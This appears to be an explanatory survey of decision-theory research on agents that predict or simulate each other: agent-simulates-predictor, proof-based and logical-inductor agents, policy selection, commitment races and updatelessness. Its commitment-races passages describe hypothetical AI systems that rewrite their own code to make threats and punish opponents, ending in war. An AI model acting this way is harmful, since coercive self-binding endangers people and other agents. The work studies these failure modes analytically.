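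Agents using the two approaches can still cooperate. Suppose FairBot(k) plays the simulator and looks for a proof that the simulator cooperates with probability 1. If it finds one, FairBot cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move, so the statement FairBot proved is true. All of this can be proved in the proof system S from the two programs, so the bounded form of Löb's theorem applies, and both agents cooperate once k is large enough. But the simulator has to run the whole proof search to learn FairBot's move.

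## When longer thinking lowers the payoff: predictors with limited time

FairBot and the simulator both need to know what the other player will do, and more computing time helps them find out. In some games, though, that knowledge is a disadvantage. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) quotes a game in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is a human, and the other is an agent that can simulate the human completely. The human reasons that the agent will foresee a 9 and answer with a 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. So the human writes 9 and gets $9, while the agent writes 1 and gets $1.

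Dai apparently invented this game. Dai believes that Gary Drescher, another contributor to LessWrong's work on decision theory, distilled it into "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), the version of Newcomb's problem mentioned earlier. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier prisoner's dilemma examples of the same difficulty.

### Agent simulates predictor

Drescher proposed ASP in April 2010, and Slepnev published it the following year in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor in ASP has far too little computing power to run the agent's code, so it relies on general facts about how the agent decides. But the agent can run the predictor from start to finish and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing.

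Whatever the agent learns, taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000. The predictor can work this out without running the agent, so it leaves the box empty. The agent simulates the predictor, finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A program containing only `return 1`, which always takes one box, would have got $1 million.

Slepnev made this precise with two proof searches. The agent searches all proofs of up to M symbols and takes the action for which it has proved the highest utility. The predictor searches all proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M, and fills the boxes according to what it proves about the agent. The predictor's proof system has an extra axiom stating that the agent's proof system is consistent. The predictor can then reason as follows.

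1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box holds X dollars, for some X.
2. It will therefore prove that one-boxing yields X and two-boxing yields X + 1,000.
3. Suppose it one-boxes anyway. It takes the action with the highest proved utility, so it must also have proved that one-boxing yields some other amount, at least X + 1,000.
4. One-boxing can't yield two different amounts, so the agent's system refutes one-boxing. But a record of the agent's run proves that it does one-box, which makes the system inconsistent.
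5. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent two-boxes.

The argument doesn't depend on the value of X or the details of the agent's search, so a modest N is enough to reach it. Increasing M doesn't help the agent, since step 1 only requires M to be large enough for the agent to simulate the predictor. The earlier example of a predictor that reasons in ZFC and an agent that reasons in PA fails in much the same way.

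One commenter called the extra axiom an unfair "epistemic advantage" and pointed out that the agent can't have a matching one. Suppose each system had an axiom stating that the other is consistent. If the agent's system were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove that inconsistency, which would contradict its own axiom and make it inconsistent too. The agent's system can prove this implication, and it has an axiom that the predictor's system is consistent, so it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the agent's system would then be inconsistent.

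The same commenter thought that without the extra axiom, the predictor would find no proof of the agent's action. The original problem doesn't specify what happens then. If the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, as one participant suggested, the agent discovers this and still ends up with $1,000.

Another suggestion was that the predictor look only for a proof that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box if it finds one. This makes the predictor resemble FairBot, but FairBot cooperates with its copy because both programs act on one particular kind of proof. An agent that compares everything it can prove would still learn what is in the box and take both boxes.

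### Finding a proof and using it

A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that using any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The answer was that the agent might well prove this, but the existing theory had no way of acting on it. The loss comes from using the long proof, so an agent that found the proof but ignored its conclusion could still get the million.

It is easy to write a program that does this:

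```
def agent():
    choice = short_search()
    notes = long_search()      # includes a simulation of the predictor
    return choice
```

This agent has noted what is in the opaque box by the time it returns its choice, but its notes don't affect that choice. To predict the choice, the predictor only has to work out the result of `short_search()` and prove that `long_search()` eventually ends.

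However, this agent ignores long proofs in every problem, even when it needs them. If taking the 10 pays 10 only after a long calculation, as in an earlier example, the agent may miss the proof and take the 5. A better rule would let it recognise, from short proofs alone, that long ones will do harm. The predictor would also have to prove within N symbols that the agent will apply the rule, or it would still expect the agent to take both boxes. And the agent would have to keep to the rule after reading a valid proof that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The reader suggested letting proofs refer to their own length, so that the payoff from using a proof could depend on its length. Slepnev wanted a theory that would do such things automatically when needed, and conceded that the formalised theory did not.

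Two harder versions of ASP, from a discussion of Alex Mennen's proposal *An approach to the Agent Simulates Predictor problem*, test whether stopping early is enough. In one, the agent gets nothing unless it outputs a complete simulation of the predictor before its choice. Mennen replied that the agent could commit to one-boxing first and finish the simulation afterwards. The predictor would simulate the agent up to the commitment and then prove that nothing the agent computes later can change it. This would need a more complicated agent that looks for useful ways to split its output into parts and decides each part separately. The agent would also have to trust itself to produce a correct simulation later, or hand that job to a subroutine simple enough to prove things about.

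In the other version, the simulation is a cryptographic key that decrypts the rules of the game, so the agent can't find out that it faces Newcomb's problem until it knows the prediction. Mennen at first had no good answer, then suggested that the agent might use the simulation to read the rules but not to reason about the predictor. The commenter who posed the problem had already asked on what principle an agent should disregard conclusions it has drawn, and Mennen's suggestion doesn't provide one.

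### The limited predictor problem

A predictor that simulates the agent can also run out of time. Dai described this case in an April 2010 mail, later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. The predictor simulates the agent exactly for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and predicts one-boxing only if the simulation returns that answer in time. The agent has 10²⁰⁰ steps to decide. Slepnev later studied the general version, the limited predictor problem, in which the predictor runs the agent for N steps and assumes it will two-box if it has not finished.

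Complexity theory shows that one program can simulate any n²-step program in about n^2.0001 steps, but no program can simulate all of them in significantly fewer than n² steps (Aaronson 2013, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*). So a predictor with slightly more time than the agent can always predict it by simulating it, while a predictor with much less time can predict only some agents, such as those that finish early.

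The problem is easy for an agent with a halting oracle. Slepnev's earlier agent of this kind leaves all the difficult computation to the oracle, which answers in a single step, so PA can prove a bound on the agent's running time. If N is larger than this bound, PA also proves that the simulation will finish and give the right answer. The agent then proves that one-boxing yields the million, and one-boxes.

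Without an oracle, the agent has to search for proofs itself, and Slepnev found that this fails for most large values of N. Suppose N is a random number with 1,000 binary digits. The predictor's code has to specify N, and a random number almost never has a description much shorter than its digits (fewer than one in a thousand numbers of this size can be described in 988 bits or less). Any proof about the world has to quote the world's code, including N, so it is more than 1,000 bits long. An agent that tries every string in order of length must first try all strings of up to 1,000 bits. There are more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, and N is less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the predictor gives up before the agent reaches a usable proof.

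In general, the proof must be longer than log N, and searching through strings of that length takes more than N steps. The agent has plenty of time to read the code, which takes only about a thousand steps in the example, but not enough to search exhaustively for a proof. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an agent that tries promising proofs first, and the program `return 1` still wins.

### An agent that reasons about its own running time

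The obstacle disappears if N is very large but has a short definition. Slepnev's solution modifies the agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*, which takes the first proofs it finds about each action and then looks for refutations up to a much greater length, f(L) = 10^L. The new agent includes its running time in the statements it tries to prove:

"If `agent()` = a and the agent runs for fewer than g(L) steps, then `world()` = u."

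Here L is the proof length at which the agent finds a proof for every action, and g(L) is an upper bound on how long the whole procedure takes if the first stage ends at L. The designer can calculate g from the agent's code. In the second stage, the agent looks for proofs, up to f(L) symbols long, that it will not take some action within g(L) steps. It then chooses as the earlier agent does.

Suppose that N is greater than g(L). If the agent returns 1 in fewer than g(L) steps, the simulation finishes within its N steps, the predictor fills the opaque box and the payoff is 1,000,000. If the agent returns 2 in fewer than g(L) steps, the payoff is 1,000. The agent can prove both statements from the world's code and the fact that g(L) is less than N, without tracing its own run or proving in advance that it will finish in time. It finds no refutation, for the same reason as the earlier agent,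 so it returns 1. It has taken fewer than g(L) steps, by the definition of g, so the condition in the first statement holds and the payoff is 1,000,000.

One reader asked whether the agent has to mention its running time, since an ordinary proof that one-boxing pays a million would imply the same bound. Slepnev answered that the agent might not find such a proof, and that adding the premise makes a proof easier to find, but allowed that the reader might be right.

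If the intended proofs have 1,000 symbols, the second stage searches proofs of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are more than 10^(10¹⁰⁰⁰) such strings, and N has to be larger than that. This is why g(L) is doubly exponential and why Slepnev's examples define N with triple exponentials or something more compact. For example, 10^(10^(10⁴)) is easily large enough and takes only a few symbols to write. A less thorough second stage would lower the bound on N, but it wouldn't help with a random N, because the first stage alone takes time exponential in L.

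Slepnev concluded from this agent that a program that chooses its output by proving what follows from it can treat other facts about itself in the same way. It could work out how the payoff depends on its running time or memory use, then choose how long to run. A sufficiently clever program might decide to waste time, or to stop after an even number of steps. The agent above handles only problems in which the payoff depends on the output and the running time, and in which returning the same answer earlier never lowers the payoff.

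A second problem in Dai's 2010 mail violates that last condition. The predictor spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps, with any shortcuts it can find, predicting which of a million boxes the agent will choose. It then puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10¹⁰⁰ + 10⁵⁰ steps and can't see the predictor's code. A quick, simple decision is the worst kind because it is the easiest to predict, so the agent should use its extra time to make its choice less predictable. An agent therefore can't rely on a general policy of deciding early and has to work out whether being predictable will help or hurt.

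In UDT2, a decision theory Dai proposed in January 2011, the agent chooses when to decide as well as what to do. From time to time, it interrupts its reasoning and considers what would happen if it turned itself into each possible program at that moment. One option is to keep thinking and reconsider later. Dai applied this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which agent A has 10¹⁰⁰ steps and agent B has vastly more. Under the older theory, B is likely to simulate A, treat A's move as settled and defect. Under UDT2, A could turn itself into a program K that cooperates only if both original agents turn themselves into K within a time limit. B can still simulate A and prove that A has become K, but it can also prove that A will defect unless B becomes K in time. With the payoffs used earlier, B gets 2 by becoming K and at most 1 otherwise.

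Dai thought UDT2 also solved ASP and both of the 2010 problems, but left out the details. UDT2 depends on an unspecified "math intuition module" to judge what would follow from each possible change. Dai later reported not being very happy with the idea.

### Keeping the prediction open

Nesov tried to solve ASP by applying the chicken rule to the predictor. Suppose the predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes and predicts two-boxing if it finds none. If the predictor is sound, it predicts one-boxing only when the agent one-boxes. Under Nesov's rule, the agent takes both boxes if it proves, within a small number of steps M, that the predictor will predict one-boxing. Such a proof would make the agent two-box and the prediction false, so the agent finds no such proof within M steps. It may still be able to prove that *if* it one-boxes, the predictor will predict this. It needs that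 proof to treat the prediction as depending on its choice.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would then predict two-boxing. Nesov replied that the rule is only meant to stop the agent from inferring the prediction outright. Dai still saw a problem, because if the predictor predicts one-boxing, a record of its run proves this. An agent that checks every proof up to a sufficient length will find that record, and the rule will then make the agent two-box.

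Nesov answered that the agent never gets that far. Suppose the predictor runs for a billion steps and the agent could run for 10²⁰, but M is a million. The record of the predictor's run is too long for the agent to reach in a million steps. If the agent finds the conditional proof before then, it one-boxes at once, which may also make its decision simple enough for the predictor to prove. So the proposal depends on the agent deciding early, and the chicken rule protects only the short period before the decision. Nesov listed proving that both programs one-box as an open problem.

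Dai also asked how the agent is supposed to know which parts of the world are "opponents" whose behaviour it should keep unpredictable, and called this a potentially show-stopping problem. If the agent applied the rule to a program whose output has nothing to do with the agent's choice, it might soon prove what the output is, and the rule would then make it take a bad action for no benefit. Nesov acknowledged that the post did not give a complete decision procedure, and suggested trying the rule on all sorts of facts, as long as each stays predictable once one assumes what the agent will do. But the agent would have to find out which facts meet that condition before it proves anything about them outright, and Nesov gave no method for this.

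### Early enough to be predicted, late enough to trust the predictor

Abram Demski later explained why a proof-searching agent has trouble choosing the right moment to stop. In Demski's example, the agent reasons in PA, and the predictor reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. The predictor has time T₁, and the agent has a much longer time, T₂.

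If the designer makes the agent stop after a time T₀ much shorter than T₁, there is no difficulty. A record of the agent's run is a proof of what the agent does, and it is short enough for the predictor to find in time. (T₀ has to be well below T₁ because the obvious kind of record, which lists the contents of the agent's memory after every step, can take about t² symbols for a run of t steps.) The agent can therefore prove that if it one-boxes, it gets the million. It finds no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes. It doesn't need to know whether the predictor's axioms are sound.

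But T₀ would be too short for other problems, in which the agent would do better to keep thinking. Demski wanted the agent to see for itself that this is a moment to stop. It would have to reason that one-boxing now pays a million, because the predictor can still prove it, and that waiting pays at most $1,000, because the predictor won't be able to follow a longer run. To reach this conclusion, the agent has to satisfy two conditions at the same proof length:

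- It is early enough that the predictor could still prove the agent's choice.
- It is late enough for the agent to have proved that the predictor makes no false predictions within its time limit.

The second condition lets the agent rule out getting money from both boxes. If the predictor might wrongly prove that the agent one-boxes, an agent that waited and took both boxes might get $1,001,000.

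The bounded form of Löb's theorem makes it hard to satisfy both. It implies that PA has no single short proof, valid for every large time limit, that whatever the predictor proves about the agent's choice is true. Suppose there were such a proof. The predictor can prove anything PA can, so the proof would also show that whatever PA proves about the choice within the limit is true. By the theorem, PA could then prove both "the agent one-boxes" and "the agent two-boxes", so it would be inconsistent.

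The agent can still establish trust for one particular limit, for instance by tracing everything the predictor does in time T₁. That proof is at least as long as the predictor's run, and an agent that searches long enough to find it runs far too long for the predictor to trace. A suitable moment could still exist if there is a shorter proof, or if the predictor can predict the agent without tracing its run, but Demski calls one "very unlikely". Demski thinks such a moment probably does exist for agents that use a logical inductor and choose a policy from an early state of its market.

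Mennen's proposal, which also uses probabilities, can lead an agent to two-box if it isn't certain that the predictor's axioms are consistent. An agent confident that it will reason correctly and one-box may treat the supposition that it two-boxes as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a suitably designed predictor would then fill the opaque box whatever the agent did. If p is the probability of inconsistency given that the agent two-boxes, two-boxing has an expected payoff of 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which exceeds 1,000,000 when p is greater than 0.999. Mennen recognised that an agent with enough confidence in itself could assign p such a high value even if it had initially thought the axioms were almost certainly consistent.

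### Is the problem fair?

Chris_Leong (2018), in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, doubted that ASP should count against a decision theory. A world that punishes every agent except those that choose by alphabetical order is unfair. Newcomb's problem passed the earlier test of fairness because its predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how it decides. But in ASP, two agents that both one-box can fare differently if one reasons in a way too complicated for the predictor to follow. A commenter under Slepnev's original post had gone further and called the problem ill-posed. In that commenter's framework, a predictor may depend on the agent's strategy (what the agent does after each possible observation) but not on the theory that produced the strategy.

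Another early critic compared the predictor to a rock, arguing that the problem's description guarantees that the box is empty, so an agent that takes both boxes has made no mistake. A reply posted thirteen years later argued that the predictor is unlike a rock because it reasons about the agent. According to the reply, it predicts two-boxing because it knows that the agent will simulate it and then take both boxes whatever it predicts, and it would have reached a different answer about a different agent.

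Dai thought a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and that ASP captures part of what happens in bargaining. Chris_Leong replied that the real world can be unfair too, and that in some games other players have a reason to get rid of anyone who becomes too rational. Dai then asked why anyone would exclude ASP if a decision theory could handle it without doing worse elsewhere. Chris_Leong suspected that none could. Dai proposed combining a theory that does well on problems like ASP with one that does well on the rest. An agent would first work out which kind of problem it faced and then use the appropriate theory.

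This works only if the agent can identify the problem quickly and the predictor can follow how it does so. In the limited predictor problem, an agent could read the code and recognise the situation long before N steps. When the rules are encrypted with a simulation of the predictor, the agent can't do this, so a combined theory could not switch early.

Slepnev had defined three classes of fair problem for these agents: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. ASP doesn't fit into any of the three, which Slepnev described as basically equivalent. Slepnev had not found a suitable class for programs without oracles, and agreed that ASP didn't seem fair "in spirit".

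In the same discussion, another commenter described a version that does seem fair. The agent faces ASP many times, and in later rounds both sides have enough computing power to know everything that happened earlier. The predictor is a logical inductor, so it eventually learns from the record any policy that the agent follows consistently, whatever the agent's code looks like. The payoff then depends only on the policy, and an agent that keeps one-boxing eventually finds the box full. An agent that expects no further rounds has less reason to keep following the policy, and a predictor that can read its code may detect this.

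## Deciding early under logical uncertainty, and which later findings to use

When a proof search reaches its limit, the agent has a list of theorems and no estimate of how likely other statements are. An agent that also assigns probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted always has an estimate to act on, so it can stop at any time. It still has to choose when to stop and, if it keeps thinking after making a plan, which later conclusions may change what it does.

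### A market in logical statements

Ordinary probability theory doesn't supply such estimates, because it requires that if A implies B, then A is no more probable than B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every statement implies a true one. A reasoner must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2, although a sensible person who hadn't calculated the digit would give 7 a probability of 10%.

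A logical inductor supplies such estimates as prices in a market. A share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so its price serves as the statement's probability. Programs called traders buy and sell the shares while a slow deductive process reveals theorems. The prices on day n are the inductor's beliefs after n days of computing. The sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be generated in polynomial time makes unbounded profits while risking only a limited amount.

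For example, suppose the market kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n grew. A trader could sell a share, wait for a proof to settle the bet, and sell another. About one share in ten would pay out, so the trader would gain 20 cents per share on average, and its total profit would grow without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price must approach 10 cents unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. For the same reason, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, prices will eventually reflect this before anyone could run the program on large inputs.

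Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion, but theirs uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. The algorithm's guarantees concern only the long run, so an agent that stops the market on day 10 may get nonsensical prices.

### Why the agent has to try things out

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) shows that an agent can fail even in the five-and-ten problem if it runs the market until the deadline and then takes the action with the highest conditional expected payoff. The failure is another spurious counterfactual, this time produced by a trader's bets instead of a proof. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to bet that the 10 is worthless. Its bets are conditional, so they are cancelled unless the agent takes the 10. The bets lower the market's expected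 payoff for taking the 10, so the agent takes the 5, and the trader gets its money back to make the same bets in the next round.

A reader suggested making the market give every action some minimum probability, without requiring the agent to ever take that action. This doesn't hurt the trader, because its bets are still cancelled. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

The usual remedy is therefore random exploration, in which the agent ignores its estimates with a small probability ε and takes an action at random. The trader loses its bets on those rounds, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost always. But random actions can be disastrous, and they teach the agent only what happens when nobody expects its action. Suppose the agent receives the amount it takes plus 100 times the market's probability that it will take the 5. An agent that always takes the 5 gets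 about 105, while one that always takes the 10 gets about 10. The market can't predict which rounds are exploration rounds, so on those rounds the bonus is the same whichever action the agent takes, and taking the 10 yields 5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and loses the bonus.

Abram Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) proposes that the agent explore in a way that others can foresee. If the agent simply uses a random source that is easy to predict, it can foresee its own exploration too, so its estimates for the other actions may again be undefined or worthless. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees a cooperative move can also defect against it, so the agent learns to defect.

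To avoid being exploited, the agent explores policies instead of single actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who cooperates with probability q against a partner who matches that probability averages 1 + q, so always cooperating is best. An opponent who foresees NicerBot therefore has a reason to cooperate, and the agent can learn that the policy works. Demski saw that this doesn't work on every opponent. Some treat the other player's prediction as fixed and defect anyway, and a shrewd one might defect on purpose to teach the agent that only a more generous policy gets results.

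The agent chooses the policy at an early stage of the market so that its estimates stay meaningful. At that stage it can't predict its own exploration, but anyone who computes for longer can.

### Choosing a policy from an early market

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski, posting as abramdemski, turned this into a full procedure. An agent with n days of computing time does the following.

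1. Run the market for f(n) days, where f(n) is much smaller than n. One option is f(n) = log n.
2. Using the prices on that day, pick the policy with the highest expected payoff from a list. Each policy is a program that takes the market's state on day n and returns an action. On rare exploration rounds, pick a policy at random instead.
3. Run the market on to day n.
4. Give its state to the chosen policy, and take the action that comes out.

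If n is a million and the logarithm is to base 2, the agent chooses its policy on day 20. The policy determines how the action will depend on the market's findings between day 20 and day one million, and it can use all, some or none of them.

A market this early may not trade in statements about problem n, since writing n down takes about as many binary digits as the market has had days. The agent therefore estimates each policy's payoff on a problem x, knowing only that f(x) equals today's date. The policy runs later and can use the real n. The list of policies also has to grow slowly. If it grows too fast, most of the estimates are poor, and the policy that looks best will usually be one the market has overpriced. With slow growth, a trader has time to profit by betting against overpriced policies, which corrects their prices.

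In agent simulates predictor (ASP), suppose the predictor runs the market for g(n) days, where f(n) < g(n) < n, and puts money in the opaque box in proportion to its probability that the agent one-boxes. The agent chooses its policy on day f(n), early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. If it chose only on day n, when it can work out exactly what is in the box, it would take both boxes. A policy that one-boxes with probability p whatever the agent later finds out earns about 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. When the agent explores the policy with p = 1, the predictor foresees that too and fills the box, so the early market can learn from smaller problems that the policy pays. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever its probability is at least 95%, the best policy one-boxes just over 95% of the time and earns almost $50 more on average than always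 one-boxing.

A short proof search has trouble here because it can't prove in time that the predictor makes no false predictions (see the previous section). A market can rely on the predictor's track record instead. If a predictor with stronger axioms has been right in a long series of smaller cases, traders who bet on its verdicts will have grown rich, and their bets raise the price of the next verdict. The price might reach 99% without a proof that the predictor is sound. Demski pointed out this difference in a comment under *Predictable Exploration*.

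The same procedure handles a bet on a digit of π, a version of counterfactual mugging. A predictor picks a distant digit whose parity it doesn't know in advance. If the digit turns out to be even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, provided it judges that the agent would have paid had the digit been even. Suppose the market settles the digit's parity after day f(n) but before day n, and the digit is even. By day n the agent knows that paying only loses $100. But on day f(n) the price of "the digit is odd" was still about 50 cents, so a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450. The agent chose that policy, so it pays. The early market needn't be very accurate, since paying looks worthwhile at any price above 1/11 of a dollar, or about 9 cents.

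### Too early and too late

If f(n) is too large, the early market prices already reflect information the agent would do better to ignore. In the π example, the market would price "the digit is odd" near zero, and the agent would refuse. In ASP, the prices would already reveal the prediction. If f(n) is too small, the agent relies on prices that reflect hardly any reasoning. With a slower-growing f, the agent also pays in bets on easier digits, but it takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. abramdemski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that pays in those bets has to take crazier possibilities seriously.

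Sometimes no choice of f works. In one of abramdemski's examples, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but runs its code only after checking that it will plant them. Planting makes the agent worse off, but never having existed would be worse still. To choose planting for that reason, the agent must pick its policy before it knows that it exists. If the designer has put facts about the agent's existence into the deductive process from the start, no time is early enough.

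abramdemski calls the method a dirty trick, because it offers no principle for choosing f. The researcher Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier market, on day f(f(n)), decide how to use the market on day f(n). Martín Soto, who had already worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra levels do give more protection against learning the wrong thing, but they also put more of the decision in the hands of a very early and silly market. How fast f should grow remains an open question. abramdemski would rather be guided by human intuitions about what to ignore. An AI that ignores too much might give up control to beings that we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate.

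Another problem, Troll Bridge, makes policy selection fail for every f that keeps growing. The agent gets 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge, but if it crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing pays 0. Then the agent's best policy is to stay, so it crosses only when exploring, and crossing does pay 0. The statement "crossing pays 0" thus follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. If f keeps growing, the early market eventually has this proof. From then on, the agent crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

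abramdemski had not checked this proof sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano suggested working out what happens if a trader with 90% of the initial money wants to cross. The answer was that the trader is ruined as soon as the deductive process proves that crossing is bad, at least if the price of a statement jumps to $1 on the day of its proof. abramdemski agreed that the argument needed more checking.

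### Testing promises instead of acting at random

Exploration causes trouble in Troll Bridge because the payoff depends on why the agent acts. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that doesn't have to randomise. It faces a long series of decisions, and in each one it chooses an option and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also considers a class of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

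- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward on these tests falls further and further below what the hypothesis promised.

Suppose one option pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which may be infeasible. One hypothesis recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. Following it always yields the promised amount, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From then on the agent's estimate is at least 0.6, and by the first condition it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, betting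 on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it takes the sure payment almost every time.

The main result is that such agents exist and take only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses they consider. Oesterheld and colleagues build one by holding an auction before each decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but none can bid more than it owns. The highest bidder determines the action, pays what it promised and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but a small allowance gives each another chance later.

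This agent can't settle for the 5 in the five-and-ten problem, because the hypothesis that predicts 10 for taking the 10 is correct whenever the agent tests it. The agent also learns to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, provided that one-boxing pays the million in the rounds when the agent tries it. In ASP, a weak predictor might not predict those tries, so the result doesn't automatically carry over. When two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma against each other, they can converge on cooperation, although each cares only about its current reward. They can also converge on many worse outcomes. Because the conditions concern only the long run, an agent may meet them and still get any particular decision wrong.

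### Racing to commit

An agent that meets an opponent only once can't wait for the long run, and if others are trying to predict it, it has a reason to choose its policy earlier than it otherwise would. According to *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), agents that care only about the consequences of their actions give in to credible threats, and make threats when they expect the other side to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore control what the other does. As in the earlier discussion of logical time, "first" refers to what each agent has learned about the other, not to clock time.

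In the number game from the previous section, the human wrote 9 and the agent settled for 1. If both players write 9 before considering what the other will do, the numbers add up to more than 10 and both get nothing.

Kokotajlo gives a more elaborate example with two AI systems. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then rewrites itself to punish anyone who bullies it, intending only to protect itself. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up at war.

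One objection is that a capable agent would see this coming and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to be first makes agents commit before they have thought of everything that a capable agent would. They would all benefit if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its own code.

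In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent can escape this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still defended a more modest claim, that the proposal could keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

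### Knowing more against being harder to exploit

Policy selection and commitment races both involve choosing which later findings an agent should act on. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) describes this choice in general terms. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from some earlier state of knowledge. Suppose that state leaves open whether the trillionth digit of π is even. If the agent lets the answer influence its actions, it can use the answer wherever it is useful, but it will no longer pay in the π bet. Ignoring the answer secures the benefit of the bet but gives up all the other uses. The agent faces the same tradeoff for every other fact it could work out.

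Soto argues that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem. If the rule for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence, and otherwise the agent must have fixed the rule earlier, when it knew less. An agent that could foresee exactly how a fact would be useful could use it only for that purpose, but agents rarely know this in advance. There is also no stage at which an agent has learned enough to stop. Someone who has thought about commitment races for three seconds doesn't know what three more minutes would bring up, and even a far more capable agent faces opponents whose reasoning has become more complex too.

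Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent can still learn as much as it likes, and that it responds to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto, who had drawn the frightened agent as a caricature, agreed. Soto sees the difficulty as the earlier self having to decide which discoveries may affect which actions. It can decide badly, and two agents with different early beliefs may make decisions that clash.

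Another reader proposed a simple rule under which calculations can change what you do but observations can't. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. It would refuse to pay in the π bet, but the reader accepted that loss because bets on mathematical facts seem rare. Soto answered that bargaining may often have the same structure, and that other agents might not follow the same rule. If they commit before thinking and you always think first, they can take advantage of you.

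A third suggestion was that an agent should not always give the best reply to someone else's commitment. Suppose that in a game of chicken, when one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1, and that both get 0 in a crash. Drivers who toss a coin to decide who swerves average 2 each. If one driver instead commits to going straight, and the other also goes straight with a probability slightly above one third, the committed driver averages slightly less than 2 and would have done better to agree to the coin toss. The responder averages only about two thirds, when it would get 1 by swerving. Soto shared the intuition but pointed out that this works only if the first driver expects such a response before committing. A driver with other beliefs might expect to win by punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, which is how Kokotajlo's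 two AI systems end up at war.

Soto doesn't think the trade-off makes cooperation hopeless. Some information seems safe for everyone to learn, including work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no one worse off. The Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on such improvements in April 2026. *Coherent Care* likewise argues against decision theories that always update, but leaves room for some updating.

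### Which findings a predictor holds fixed

Stuart Armstrong suggested looking for muggings at the very start and deciding then how to handle them. In reply, abramdemski said that the earliest market couldn't recognise muggings, and that findings don't divide neatly into those to use and those to ignore. The better question is how each finding should affect the action. *Doubts about Updatelessness* answers this for one kind of case. The agent should first learn everything that stays the same in the situation the predictor imagines, and only then choose its policy.

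The post's example has two random bits. The agent gains $2 if the second bit is 1, provided it would have paid $1 had that bit been 0. The first bit is a clue to the second, matching it 75% of the time. An agent that ignores the clue and always pays when asked averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. An agent that pays only when the clue is 1 averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25 in that half of cases and nothing in the other half, which is $0.625 overall, so it does better by using the clue. This holds only if the predictor keeps the clue fixed when it imagines the second bit coming out differently. If the predictor would change the clue as well, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

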